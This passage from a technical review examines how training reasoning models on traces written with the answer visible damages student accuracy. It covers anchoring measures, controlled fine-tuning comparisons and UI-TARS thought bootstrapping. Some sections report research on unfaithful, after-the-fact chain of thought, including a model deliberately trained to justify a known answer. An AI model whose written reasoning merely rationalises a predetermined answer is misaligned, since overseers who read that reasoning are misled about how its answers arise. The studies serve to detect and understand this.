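Peng and colleagues plot each trace by its trajectory and probabilistic anchoring and divide the plane into four zones. They calibrate the plane with four control texts. Two are extremes, a blind trace and the answer itself in place of a trace, and the other two are artificial texts designed to score high on only one measure. The last column gives the share of traces from the plain answer-visible prompt that fall in each zone.

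| Zone | Trajectory anchoring | Probabilistic anchoring | Control text | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason | Low | Low | A trace written without the answer | 38.0% |
| Encode | Low | High | A blind trace, then neutral padding and a jumble of terms from the answer | 19.8% |
| Monitor | High | Low | The opening of the answer with most content words replaced by placeholders | 26.9% |
| Copy | High | High | The answer itself | 15.3% |

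The jumbled terms make the answer easy to guess, but their order is hard to predict even for a model that can see the answer. A model that can see the original answer can predict the next function word or placeholder in the redacted one, but a reader learns little from the redacted answer.

The borders between zones depend on which generation methods are compared, so they are less natural than the zones' names suggest. Peng and colleagues rescale each measure so that the blind traces' average is 0 and the median of the four methods they compare is 50, then draw the border at 50. On this scale, the plain prompt scores 41.9 for lexical, 47.5 for trajectory and 52.3 for probabilistic anchoring. With a different set of methods, the borders would move and some traces would change zones even if their text stayed the same. In the original units, a trace can have about 14 times the average entropy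 reduction of a blind trace and still count as Reason. The 38.0% is therefore the share of traces with low anchoring relative to this group of methods, which isn't the same as the share that derive their answers.

When Peng and colleagues repeated the analysis with Qwen3-8B, the plain prompt's shares hardly changed (37.6%, 19.4%, 26.3% and 16.7%). However, the control text for Encode, which was built to have low trajectory anchoring, had a high score of 70 and fell in the Copy zone. A zone therefore doesn't mean quite the same thing for every model.

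### Guesses, hidden answers and proofs

A solver without the answer might write, "Probably Jupiter. To check, Saturn takes about eleven hours and Jupiter about ten, and the other planets take longer." This reasoning is honest but counts as answer-first. Such early guesses are common. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) notes that long traces often contain several intermediate answers. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found that models kept reasoning for about as long after a first step that was enough to reach the correct answer as after a wrong one.

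In Lee and colleagues' matched pairs, the answer-conditioned trace was answer-first on 438 problems, and the blind trace was also answer-first on 48.9% of these. On the other 497 problems, the blind trace was answer-first 6.0% of the time. So about half of the traces that the rule flags belong to problems where the same model mentions the answer early without having seen it. Some of these mentions may be accidental, since an answer such as 2 can easily turn up in the working.

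Once a trace contains the answer, showing the model the answer adds little, so trajectory anchoring is low for most of a trace that states the answer early, whether the model guessed it honestly or was given it. In Lee and colleagues' data, 41.9% of answer-conditioned traces mention the answer within the first 5% of the trace, before the first of the five positions that Peng and colleagues sample. Trajectory anchoring may therefore understate how much the known answer shaped the traces that the answer-first rate is meant to detect.

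Conversely, a trace can depend on the answer without ever naming it, such as "Size matters most here, so pick the largest planet." Size is a bad reason here, and a generator may have chosen it only because it leads to Jupiter. The trace isn't answer-first, and its lexical anchoring is zero. Peng and colleagues' redacted answers show how misleading word overlap can be. On Qwen3-8B, these answers scored 6.8 for lexical anchoring, below the 15.4 of genuine blind traces, but 100 for trajectory anchoring.

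Trajectory anchoring is the right kind of measure for this case, but it uses the change in entropy, which measures how confident a model is and not what it is confident about. Suppose a model gives "smallest" a probability of 90% and "largest" 10% without the answer, and seeing the answer reverses the two. The answer has changed the direction of the trace, but the entropy is the same, so the score is zero. Peng and colleagues also report divergences between the two full distributions, which would detect the change.

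An answer in the prompt can also make the next token easier to predict for reasons unrelated to the solution. *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026) notes that a worked solution can affect a model's notation, style and structure even if it contains no information about the current problem. The paper studies self-distillation, in which a model with the solution in its prompt guides the training of the same model without it. *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) cites evidence that giving the guiding model the solution to a different problem can work as well as giving it the right one, or better. A natural control for trajectory anchoring would be to put the answer to another question in the prompt and subtract the entropy reduction it causes. The remainder would be closer to the effect of knowing this particular answer.

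Probabilistic anchoring works worst on sound proofs. A complete derivation makes its conclusion easy to predict, so it scores high however the generator produced it. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, had three open models write traces, without seeing the answers, for problems from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers. Four weaker models then had to answer from the traces without further reasoning. With the complete traces, they were almost as accurate as the models that wrote them, although they solved only 16% to 46% of the problems alone. The researchers also revealed each trace in ten steps to find out where the help came from. In 94.5% of cases where the original model was right and the weaker model answered correctly at some point, the weaker model first did so only once the trace had stated the answer.

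Answer-blind reasoning in competition maths can therefore make its answer almost fully predictable, whereas Peng and colleagues' blind traces reduced the answer's surprisal by only 0.26%. This is probably because an AIME answer is a single number that the trace usually states, while a chatbot's reply can be worded in many ways that a good trace doesn't determine. On AIME, blind traces would already score near the maximum, so answer-conditioned traces could score only slightly higher. A sound proof with low trajectory anchoring would also fall in the Encode zone, so some of the 19.8% there may be good reasoning.

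Older work on explanations treats the same kind of quantity as a sign of quality. *RORA* (2024) describes scoring an explanation by how much information it gives about the correct label, and warns that a bad explanation can score very high by restating the label. *REV* (2022) counts only the information beyond what is in an empty restatement of the answer, such as "The planet with the shortest day is Jupiter." This helps separate reasoning from repetition, but it doesn't show whether the generator had the answer, since a generator that had it can still add true and relevant facts.

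Cheng and colleagues' experiment suggests another way to separate reasoning from repetition, by cutting the trace before it states the answer and having another model continue it. In the experiment, 88% of first successes on AIME came before the answer appeared, so the partial reasoning was useful in itself. But a strong model may solve the problem despite a poor trace, so the result also depends on which model continues it.

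### Comparing sets of traces

Because of these cases, none of the measures can prove that a particular trace is a rationalisation. They are more informative when used to compare traces that the same generator wrote for the same questions with and without the answer. Genuine early guesses, accidental mentions and easily predicted answers occur in both sets, so a difference between the sets is better evidence that showing the answer changed the reasoning. For Qwen3-8B, the answer-first rate differs by 20.8 points between the two sets.

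The gap varies widely between models. Lee and colleagues found gaps of 26.6 points for Qwen3-4B, 17.9 for Llama-Nemotron-8B and 11.1 for GLM-Z1-9B. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B the gap was −0.2 points, so showing the answer didn't make that model state it earlier. The model may still have used the answer in ways that don't affect where the answer appears in the trace.

The generator also limits which measures a developer can use. The answer-first rate and lexical anchoring need only text, so they work with closed models. Trajectory anchoring, like importance weighting, needs token probabilities, which are often unavailable for closed models. Developers can get probabilities from an open model instead, but they then measure how the answer affects that model's predictions, not the generator's.

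A large effect of the answer on a model's predictions also doesn't show that the traces are bad for training. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) compared the predictions of two copies of a model and measured how much the gap between them increased when one copy's prompt included the solution. The gap grew in all 12 settings, and nearly twice as much on traces written in the model's thinking mode as on traces written with that mode off. Yet training on the traces written with thinking off produced the largest lasting gains.

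## What a student model learns from answer-conditioned traces

Anchoring scores describe a set of traces. To find out whether the traces are harmful, researchers have to train a student on them and test it on new questions.

Training on answer-conditioned traces may cause a kind of overfitting, where a model learns features of its training data that don't carry over to new data. Here, those features are patterns in the reasoning that come from the generator knowing the answer. Suppose many traces open by naming a number and then argue for it. The number is always right in the training data because the generator could see the answer. A student that learns to open the same way has to guess the number, and it may then argue for a wrong guess.

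A student can learn a way of working that depends on knowing the answer in advance, even from traces that are sound at every step. This differs from memorising the training questions, which would help the student on those questions without changing how it works on others, and from learning wrong answers, which the final-answer filter has already removed. Some of the damage may also come from bad reasoning that the filter lets through. *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling* (2024) uses the term "spurious correctness" for cases where a weak model can't reason its way to an answer it has seen and copies it anyway, and warns that students can overfit to such traces.

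A student's dependence on help is easiest to see when the help is in its own prompt. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) compares two models, one trained with a correct rationale in every prompt and one given a rationale only after it failed. When the test prompts also included a correct rationale, the first model did slightly better. Without one, the first model scored 33.6% on a maths benchmark and the second scored 38.4%. A student trained on answer-conditioned traces never sees the hint, so any dependence has to come from the text of the traces.

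### The same problems with and without the answer

The clearest test is the 2026 experiment by Lee and colleagues that produced the 935 pairs of traces in the previous section. For the answer-conditioned traces, Lee and colleagues gave the answer in the prompt and asked for reasoning that arrives at it. They kept only problems with a correct trace of each kind. They then fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-8B on the blind traces and another on the answer-conditioned traces, with the same settings. Each student trained on its traces once, in batches of 48, for about 20 weight updates.

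The table gives the students' accuracy in per cent, averaged over three training runs. MATH-500 is a set of 500 problems from MATH. The two code rows come from a separate pair of students trained on 379 basic Python problems, with the reference solution in place of the answer.

| Test | Blind traces | Answer-conditioned traces |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 95.4 | 90.5 |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 95.1 | 78.9 |
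| Minerva (graduate science and engineering) | 48.7 | 38.5 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 (harder competition maths) | 71.7 | 44.4 |
| MBPP+ (basic Python) | 68.3 | 58.8 |
| HumanEval+ (Python functions) | 72.8 | 63.6 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | 54.8 | 54.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (multiple-choice science) | 37.6 | 40.2 |

On MATH-500, the blind student beat the student trained on answer-conditioned traces by 15.6 to 16.6 points in every run. In one run, it solved 86 problems that the other student missed, and missed 8 that the other solved. Memorisation can't explain the difference, since both students saw the same problems once. The blind student did no better than the untrained model, which scored 95.2, so the whole gap is damage from the answer-conditioned traces. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a strong model gains anything from training on its own blind traces.

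The loss grows with difficulty. As a share of the problems the blind student solved, it is about 5% on GSM8K, 17% on MATH-500, 21% on Minerva and 38% on AIME. Within MATH-500, the two students tied on the easiest of the five levels, and the gap was about 14 points on the second level, 21 on the fourth and 19 on the fifth. This pattern is consistent with damage to the search for an answer, because easy problems need little search.

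Answer-conditioned traces are usually shorter, so a student might lose accuracy just from learning to write less. To test this, Lee and colleagues cut each blind trace to the length of the answer-conditioned trace for the same problem, kept the correct answer at the end, and trained another student on the shortened traces. That student scored 95.0 on MATH-500. In code, the same truncation gave 70.7 on MBPP+, compared with 70.8 for full-length blind traces and 59.2 for answer-conditioned traces in the same two runs. Training on a blind trace that stops partway through its derivation therefore does much less harm than training on an answer-conditioned trace of the same length.

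The code results are noisier than the maths results. The three MBPP+ runs gave gaps of 11.9, 5.3 and 11.3 points, and the HumanEval+ gap is only 1.6 times its standard error.

The students did not clearly differ on the multiple-choice tests. Lee and colleagues explain that a model answers these tests by picking an option, which needs little derivation. That is plausible for MMLU but less so for GPQA-Diamond, whose graduate-level questions often take several steps. In Lee and colleagues' tests, the untrained Qwen3-8B scored 41.9 on GPQA-Diamond. The same model scored 58.1 in tests by Peng and colleagues, who found a loss on that benchmark after answer-visible training. If Lee and colleagues' test drew less on the model's reasoning, it would also be less likely to reveal damage to that reasoning.

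### Failing to derive and failing to finish

The answer-conditioned student gave wrong answers more often than the blind student, and it also failed more often to reach an answer at all. In one MATH-500 run, it produced no usable answer within its limit of 32,768 tokens on 7.4% of problems, compared with 0.4% for the blind student. On the problems that both students finished, it scored 9.5 points lower. Failing to finish therefore accounts for about 7 points of that run's 15.6-point gap, and faulty derivations account for about 9. Both differences were larger when Qwen3-4B was both generator and student. The answer-conditioned student then gave no usable answer on 12.6% of problems, compared with 1.8% for the blind student, and scored 21.1 points lower on the problems both finished.

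The model would probably not solve many of the unfinished problems with a longer token limit. When Lee and colleagues varied the limit, the gap was widest at 8,000 tokens and narrowed at higher limits, but it did not close at any limit they tested.

Although the answer-conditioned student trained on the shorter traces, it wrote longer ones on MATH-500, averaging about 17,900 characters against the other student's 13,900. Lee and colleagues suggest that it never learned how to derive an unknown answer, so it keeps writing without converging. A generator that knows the answer can stop as soon as its reasoning gets there. Its traces may therefore contain few examples of judging whether a result is right, which the student has to do when it solves a problem without the answer.

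### The traces that name the answer early

If the damage comes from traces that argue towards a known answer, it should be concentrated in the traces that look most like this. Lee and colleagues divided the 935 answer-conditioned traces by the answer-first rule (whether the answer appears in the first fifth of the reasoning) and trained a separate student on each part. Early mentions are more common on some problems than others, so they also trained two students on the blind traces for the same two groups of problems. These are the MATH-500 scores from one run:

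| Problems | Blind traces | Answer-conditioned traces |
|---|---|---|
| 438 with an early answer in the answer-conditioned trace | 94.0 | 64.2 |
| 497 without one | 94.8 | 86.2 |

The loss is 29.8 points in the first row and 8.6 in the second, a difference of 21.2 points. Over three runs, the difference averaged 16.9 points. The choice of problems doesn't explain it, because the blind students scored almost the same. Trace length doesn't explain it either, because the early-answer traces were longer (21,400 characters against 18,300). The student trained on early-answer traces also failed to finish more often, giving no usable answer to 15.4% of the problems, compared with 1.6% for the student trained on late-answer traces.

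The early-answer student trained on only 438 traces, or about nine updates at the same batch size, yet it scored about 15 points lower than the student trained on all 935 answer-conditioned traces. A change that quick looks more like a switch in reasoning style than a loss of mathematical knowledge.

Training on the late-answer traces still lowered the student's score by 8.6 points. A generator can use the answer without writing it down early, as the previous section showed, and the answer-first rule misses traces written this way. Dropping the early-answer traces would therefore remove much of the harm but not all of it.

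### Predicting the loss before training

Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with eight reasoning models, each trained on its own traces, and compared the rise in the answer-first rate with the accuracy lost on MATH-500. The table's second column gives the rise in percentage points, and the last column gives the gap between the two students.

| Model | Rise in answer-first rate | Untrained | Blind | Answer-conditioned | Gap |
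|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26.6 | 96.0 | 94.0 | 64.8 | 29.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 26.2 | 92.6 | 89.6 | 59.8 | 29.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.8 | 95.2 | 95.1 | 78.9 | 16.2 |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 17.9 | 95.4 | 92.2 | 74.6 | 17.6 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 11.1 | 94.4 | 94.8 | 82.6 | 12.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 11.0 | 79.6 | 89.7 | 82.4 | 7.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 9.3 | 88.2 | 92.2 | 83.4 | 8.8 |
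| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −0.2 | 77.8 | 65.8 | 64.6 | 1.2 |

The correlation between the rise and the gap is 0.96. For four of the models, Lee and colleagues recorded a prediction before they evaluated the students. They predicted a gap of 17.4 points for Llama-Nemotron-8B and found 17.6. For Qwen3-1.7B they predicted 24.4 and found 29.8, though the gap shrank to 24.8 when they trained on four times as many traces. The other two predictions were low by one or two points. A developer could screen a generator this way with little compute, since measuring the answer-first rate requires only a sample of its traces.

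The correlation comes from only eight models in four families, and its 95% interval runs from 0.79 to 0.99. Models that start out more accurate also have more to lose, and untrained accuracy correlates with the gap at 0.76. The answer-first rise still predicts the gap well after controlling for untrained accuracy (partial correlation 0.91). A ninth model, Phi-4-reasoning, had the largest rise, at 45.5 points, but Lee and colleagues left it out because both of its students broke down and scored under 5%.

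The last row of the table is weaker evidence than it appears. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B lost 12 points from training on its own blind traces, so the small gap is between two students that both got worse with training. The untrained score of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is also doubtful. It is 79.6 here, but other researchers measured 92.2 for the same model on the same test. This model's small apparent gain even from answer-conditioned traces may therefore be an effect of how Lee and colleagues ran the test.

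### Traces from another model

The students described so far learned from their own traces, but Lee and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on traces from models of other families. With Llama-Nemotron-8B as the generator, the student scored 94.0 on MATH-500 after training on blind traces and 79.2 after training on answer-conditioned ones. With GLM-Z1-9B, it scored 93.0 and 82.8, respectively.

Lee and colleagues argue that answer-conditioned traces are off-policy, meaning the student would be unlikely to write them unaided. However, blind traces from a different model are also off-policy for Qwen3-8B, and they lower its score by only one or two points. Unfamiliar text alone therefore doesn't explain why the harmful sets cause a loss of ten points or more. In all of those sets, the generator could see the answer.

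Results were less stable for a small student. When Qwen3-1.7B was trained on Qwen3-8B's traces, answer-conditioning lowered its score by an average of 6.9 points, but the drops in the three runs were 16.8, −0.2 and 4.0 points.

### Missing expressions of doubt

*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar loss. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 92.2 on MATH-500 before training, 90.9 after fine-tuning on 800 of its own correct blind traces, and 65.5 after fine-tuning on 800 correct traces it had written with a full solution in view. The corresponding AIME 2024 scores were 54.8, 51.0 and 20.2.

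Kim and colleagues attribute the loss to missing expressions of doubt. They counted ten words, including "wait", "hmm", "maybe" and "check", in traces for 100 problems that the model could solve only some of the time. Blind traces averaged 183 of these words, and traces written from a full solution averaged 9. The blind traces were seven times longer, which explains part of the gap, but they also had a higher rate per 100 tokens, about 1.4 compared with 0.5. A solver uses such words when it questions a step and considers another. A student trained on traces that never change course may not learn to change course when its own first approach is wrong.

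To test this, they ran ordinary reinforcement learning with an added penalty on the ten words, and accuracy fell. The traces also became shorter, so the test doesn't fully separate the effect of doubt from that of length. The fine-tuning comparison has the same weakness, because the blind traces averaged about 12,000 tokens and the others about 2,000. The length-matched controls by Lee and colleagues make length a less likely explanation, but they don't show that expressions of doubt are the cause.

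The 26.7-point loss is also an extreme case, because the generator could copy from a solution that included all of the earlier reasoning. When Kim and colleagues removed that reasoning and left only the short written solution, the traces were nearly as long as the blind ones and contained 160 words of doubt. Most pipelines show the generator something closer to this short solution, or just the final answer. No student was fine-tuned on these traces, so the size of the loss they would have caused is unknown.

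Training a student towards a model that can see the solution doesn't always lower accuracy. Kim and colleagues examined self-distillation, where such a model scores each token of traces the student wrote without seeing the solution. Earlier work had found that this beat standard reinforcement learning on a chemistry dataset and shortened the traces. That dataset has only six types of question, and the test questions are of the same types. When Kim and colleagues trained on up to 128 maths problems, self-distillation also reached high training scores quickly. With 512 problems it began to fall behind, and on unseen competition problems it did worst when the training set was smallest. Confident, direct reasoning seems to work on familiar kinds of problem, which need little search.

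*Tailoring Teaching to Aptitude* (2026) reports that training a student to match a copy of itself that has extra information shortened its answers and reduced exploration without making it more accurate. The student's ability to carry out steps stayed roughly intact.

### Losses outside the training domain

Peng and colleagues found the largest drop, in an experiment closer to how developers build training sets. They took 100,000 requests from LMArena, had Qwen3-Max write the answers, and had a 235-billion-parameter model write the reasoning while seeing each answer. After Qwen3-8B trained on the plain version of these traces, its score fell from 70.0 to 33.3 on AIME 2025 and from 58.1 to 49.5 on GPQA-Diamond. The larger Qwen3-32B lost less, falling from 73.3 to 56.7 on AIME 2025 and from 64.1 to 60.6 on GPQA-Diamond.

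The drop can't all be attributed to the visible answers. LMArena requests are mostly everyday ones, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the training data lacked maths comparable to competition problems. Training on 100,000 chatbot requests may weaken a model's competition maths regardless of who wrote the reasoning. The out-of-domain tests also didn't include a student trained on blind traces for the same requests, a comparison that would settle the question.

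Comparing students trained on the same requests and answers but with differently written reasoning is a better guide, since the missing maths affects them all equally. Qwen3-8B scored 40.0 on AIME 2025 after training on traces whose generator first wrote an abstract outline and then followed it, which lowers all three anchoring scores. It scored 44.2 when a generator specially trained in this format wrote the traces. The higher score recovers about 30% of the drop, so at least that much depended on how the generator wrote the traces.

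AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the difference between 33.3 and 44.2 is about three problems. GPQA-Diamond provides firmer evidence because it has 198 questions, and the score rose from 49.5 to 56.6, or about 14 more correct answers. The comparison shows that the traces mattered, but it doesn't prove that anchoring was the reason, because outlines also change how a trace is organised and the best version used a generator with extra training.

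In the students' own domain, training on answer-visible traces seems to lower scores only slightly. Peng and colleagues compared blind and answer-visible traces on a set of 16,000 requests, testing the students on ArenaHard, a benchmark of open-ended requests on which another model judges the replies. The blind student scored 45.2 and the plain answer-visible one 44.0. With a different model as generator and judge, the scores were 37.8 and 35.4. The blind traces also came with their own answers, so the reasoning wasn't the only difference. On open-ended requests, a student can miss the reference answer and still write a good reply, which may be why answer-visible traces hurt scores less there than in competition maths.

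### Whether students inherit the habit of justifying

To see how training had affected the students' reasoning as well as their accuracy, Lee and colleagues measured the answer-first rate in the students' own MATH-500 traces. The prompts contained no answer, so the researchers looked for the first mention of whatever answer the student finally gave. The rate was 38.7% for the untrained model, 36.5% for the blind student and 48.7% for the answer-conditioned student. Because harder problems might change the rate, they also compared the two students on the 390 problems that both solved, and a gap of 9.8 points remained.

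The early answers are often wrong. The answer-conditioned student's traces were answer-first 44.7% of the time when it got the problem right and 74.2% of the time when it got the problem wrong. The student may be committing to a guess and then writing reasoning to support it. But it may also try an early guess mainly on problems it can't otherwise solve, so these figures don't prove that the early guess caused the error.

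The size of the effect depends on the measure, because the answer-conditioned student writes longer traces and the first fifth of its reasoning therefore covers more text. When Lee and colleagues instead counted mentions within a fixed number of characters, the gap on problems of matched difficulty shrank to between 2.3 and 4.4 points. The student picks up some of the habit, but the gap is much smaller than the 20.8 points in the training data.

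In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) tried to create such a habit by fine-tuning OLMo-3-7B, an open reasoning model, on three tasks: making a binary string alternate, calculating dates and finding the largest island in a grid. The model had the correct answer in its prompt and learned to write out reasoning before repeating it. They trained a comparison model on the same reasoning without the answer in the prompt.

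To detect the habit, they used a score called necessity. Let p be the probability that the model gives to its answer after its own trace, and p₀ the probability when it must answer without one. The score is

(log p − log p₀) / −(log p + log p₀).

If the trace raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.9, the score is about 0.91. If the probability is 0.9 either way, the score is 0, because the model didn't need the trace. On all three tasks, necessity fell further below its starting value as training went on, and it fell more than in the comparison model. The score therefore detected the model that Liu and colleagues had built to reason after the fact.

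That was an easy case because the answer was also in the prompt during testing. The model could copy it even with the trace removed, so a low necessity score was almost guaranteed. Liu and colleagues didn't test whether the habit persists when the prompt doesn't include the answer, which is the situation a student trained on answer-conditioned traces faces. Measuring necessity in the two students that Lee and colleagues trained would be a more direct test. If the answer-conditioned student had settled on its answers before reasoning, its score should be lower than the blind student's on problems that both solve.

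Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *One Student, Many Teachers* that a student inherits backward reasoning from a teacher that can see the answer. Their results only weakly support this. After self-distillation with the answer visible to the teacher, a small Qwen model gained one point on science questions and about four on maths, but lost two on biology. The model made little progress, but it did not collapse in the way seen in fine-tuning. They also found that the teacher's ten most likely next tokens overlapped with the student's by at least 85%, so the student may have had little to learn from the teacher.

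Studies of other models suggest that models trained to imitate traces can still use their reasoning to arrive at an answer. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) found that models trained on the traces of stronger reasoning models often changed their predicted answer after reasoning. Instruction-tuned models changed theirs less often, and their reasoning frequently justified the answer they had already predicted. Chua and Evans found in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) that reasoning models were much more likely than ordinary ones to mention a cue in the prompt that had influenced their answer. They also found signs that training with reward models makes explanations less faithful. Neither study compared blind with answer-conditioned training data, but both indicate that the kind of training affects how closely a model's stated reasoning matches what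 determines its answers.

### Why hints helped the Self-Taught Reasoner

These results seem to conflict with STaR, where hints raised GPT-J's accuracy on CommonsenseQA. One difference is the models' ability before training. GPT-J answered only 36.6% of the questions correctly, and its traces were a few sentences long, with little checking or backtracking for hints to disrupt. Qwen3-8B already solved 95.2% of MATH-500 through long reasoning, which training could easily damage.

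Hints also had a different purpose in STaR. Lee and colleagues used only problems that Qwen3-8B could solve without the answer, so hints added no new problems to the training set. In STaR, hints raised the share of CommonsenseQA questions with a usable trace from 69.7% to 86.7%. Half of this increase came from hinted traces and half from questions the model had learned to solve unaided, perhaps partly because of hinted traces in earlier rounds. Zelikman and colleagues gave hints only after a failed attempt, so hinted traces became less common as the model improved and made up only about a tenth of the final training set.

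The tasks also differed. CommonsenseQA is multiple choice, the format in which Lee and colleagues found no loss. In the multi-digit addition problems, the numbers determine every step, so a correct trace looks the same whether or not the generator saw the answer.

Lee and colleagues reproduced STaR's rescue step with Qwen3-8B to see how it affects a modern model. They trained one student on only the model's correct blind traces, and another on those traces plus hinted traces for the problems the model had failed. The first student scored 95.2 on MATH-500 and the second 91.2. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the scores were 92.2 and 90.7. In both cases, the harm from the hinted traces outweighed the benefit of the extra problems.

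Hinted traces made up 45.8% of the training set, and if the harm were proportional to their share, the loss would be about seven points rather than four. Lee and colleagues think the newly covered problems may have offset some of the harm. The share was also more than four times as large as in STaR's final CommonsenseQA set, so a pipeline that needs few hinted traces should lose less. A model that already solves 95% of the test has little room to benefit from new problems, which makes this a hard test for STaR's argument.

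Unweighted answer-conditioned traces look most harmful when a capable reasoning model trains on them and then has to derive its answers. The students that gained in the experiments by Zhou and colleagues and by Ruan and colleagues fit this pattern, since neither started as a strong reasoning model.

It is uncertain how far these results extend to larger models and other tasks. The students in these fine-tuning experiments had at most 32 billion parameters, and those of Lee and colleagues had at most 14 billion. Within the Qwen3 family, the loss was smaller for the 8-billion-parameter model than for the two smaller ones, and smaller again for the 32-billion-parameter model in the tests by Peng and colleagues, so it may shrink further in the largest models. Six of the eight rows in the cross-model table come from single training runs. The evidence is also mostly from mathematics, with some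 code, whereas developers rely on answer-conditioned traces most heavily for recorded computer use. There, the "answer" is a single click, the reasoning is often a short paragraph, and much of the difficulty is in reading the screen, so the loss in maths is a poor guide to the loss in a computer-use agent.

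## Thought bootstrapping: sampling without the answer until the trace reaches it

A developer can avoid answer-conditioned traces by hiding the answer from the generator and sampling until a trace reaches it. Qin, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *UI-TARS*, named this method thought bootstrapping and used it to train a computer-use agent at ByteDance and Tsinghua University. They had about 150,000 public recordings of phone and web use, plus their own desktop recordings. These contained screenshots and actions but no reasoning, so the researchers added thoughts in two stages.

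### One click, annotated twice

The first stage uses ActRe, a method from earlier work. A vision-language model goes through each recording in order and writes a thought for every step with the recorded action in view:

tₙ = VLM(instruction, (o₁, t₁, a₁), …, (oₙ₋₁, tₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁), oₙ, aₙ).

Here o is a screenshot, t is a thought and a is an action. The model therefore writes the thought for step n from the instruction, the history, the current screen and the action it must explain. Qin and colleagues prompted it to reason in particular ways, such as splitting the task into parts, noticing when a part is finished and recovering from a failed action.

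They also explain what is wrong with these thoughts. Because the model knows the action in advance, its thought may match the action only "at a superficial level" and leave out the reasoning that would lead to it. In the second stage, an early version of UI-TARS gets the instruction, the history and the screenshot, but not the action. It then samples several pairs, each with a thought and an action:

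(t̂ᵢ, âᵢ) = UI-TARS_early(instruction, (o₁, t₁, a₁), …, (oₙ₋₁, tₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁), oₙ), for i = 1, …, max-try.

The pipeline keeps a thought t̂ᵢ whose action âᵢ equals the recorded action aₙ.

As an invented example, suppose the instruction is to book the cheapest Friday flight to Rome. The screen lists three flights, at €140, €95 and €120, and the person clicked the second one. In the ActRe stage, the model sees this click and might write, "The second flight goes to Rome on Friday, so I will select it." This is true and agrees with the click, but it is equally true of the other two flights. In the bootstrapping stage, the early checkpoint might produce these four pairs:

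| Thought | Action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The top result is usually the cheapest. | Click the first flight | Discarded |
| Sorting by price will put the cheapest flight first. | Click "Sort" | Discarded |
| The second flight leaves at a convenient time. | Click the second flight | Matches |
| The fares are €140, €95 and €120, so the second flight is the cheapest. | Click the second flight | Matches |

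Qin and colleagues wanted thoughts like the comparison of fares. But the thought about a convenient time also passes, and the sensible plan to sort by price fails.

Comparing clicks requires some tolerance, since two clicks on the same button rarely have identical coordinates. A wide tolerance accepts clicks on neighbouring buttons, while a narrow one rejects good clicks near a button's edge.

The early checkpoint probably learned to write thoughts from the ActRe stage, so the thoughts it samples without seeing the action may still resemble, in some ways, thoughts written backwards from an action. Qin and colleagues say that they added thoughts to all their recordings. Blind sampling is bound to fail on some steps, so the final training set probably contains thoughts from both stages.

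The paper doesn't compare its agent with an otherwise identical one trained without thought bootstrapping. Its one experiment on reasoning uses different prompts to make the same 7-billion-parameter model act with or without a written thought. On three benchmarks that resembled the training data, thoughts slightly lowered accuracy when the model had one attempt, but raised it when the model had 16 or 64. On AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks with no matching training data, thoughts helped even with one attempt. This supports training agents to write thoughts, but it doesn't show whether blind thoughts are better than ActRe ones. The largest UI-TARS model completed 24.6% of OSWorld tasks, a strong result in January 2025, but so many other parts of the training were new that the score is weak evidence of bootstrapping's effect.

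### How many tries it takes

Hiding the answer brings back the cost that led developers to show it. Let p be the chance that one try ends on the correct answer. If the tries are independent, the generator needs 1/p tries on average, and the chance of at least one success in k tries is

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

| Chance per try | Average tries needed | Coverage with 8 tries | Coverage with 64 tries |
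|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | 90% | nearly 100% |
| 0.02 | 50 | 15% | 73% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.8% | 6% |

Limiting the number of tries saves money because the generator stops trying on hard problems. It doesn't change the average number of tries per successful trace for a given problem. If the generator stops at its first success, that average is 1/p with or without a limit, where p is the chance that a single try succeeds.

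Lee and colleagues, who found that blind traces trained much better students in mathematics, write that answer-blind generation "costs nothing extra". This is roughly true for a model that already solves most of its training problems, but a problem it solves 2% of the time takes 50 attempts on average, compared with one or two when the generator can see the answer.

The resulting training set over-represents easy problems. Suppose half the problems have a 25% success rate and half have a 2% success rate. If the model tries each problem eight times and the developer keeps one correct trace per solved problem, 86% of the kept traces come from the easier half. If the developer keeps every correct trace, the share rises to 93%, because each easy problem also tends to produce more correct traces.

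The formula overestimates coverage when it uses one average success rate for a whole dataset. In the command-line experiment by Zhu and colleagues, the average was 41% per try. If every step had had that rate, eight tries would have covered more than 98% of the steps, but they covered only 74%. Extra tries helped less because the generator was nearly always right on some steps and nearly always wrong on others.

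Computer-use models show the same pattern. *GUI-Libra* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 398 steps from AndroidControl, a collection of recorded phone tasks, after correcting errors in its labels. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a later agent in the UI-TARS series, matched the recorded action on 45.2% of steps with one try and 63.1% with four. If every step had the same 45.2% chance of a match on each try, four tries would have given 91%.

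Some competition mathematics problems also remain unsolved after many samples. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *HEAL*, sampled 64 solutions per problem from Qwen3-32B on AIME 2025 and found no correct one for about 13% of the hard problems. The model may still be able to solve some of these, since a problem with a 2% success rate has a 27% chance of remaining unsolved after 64 attempts.

### Reaching the harder problems

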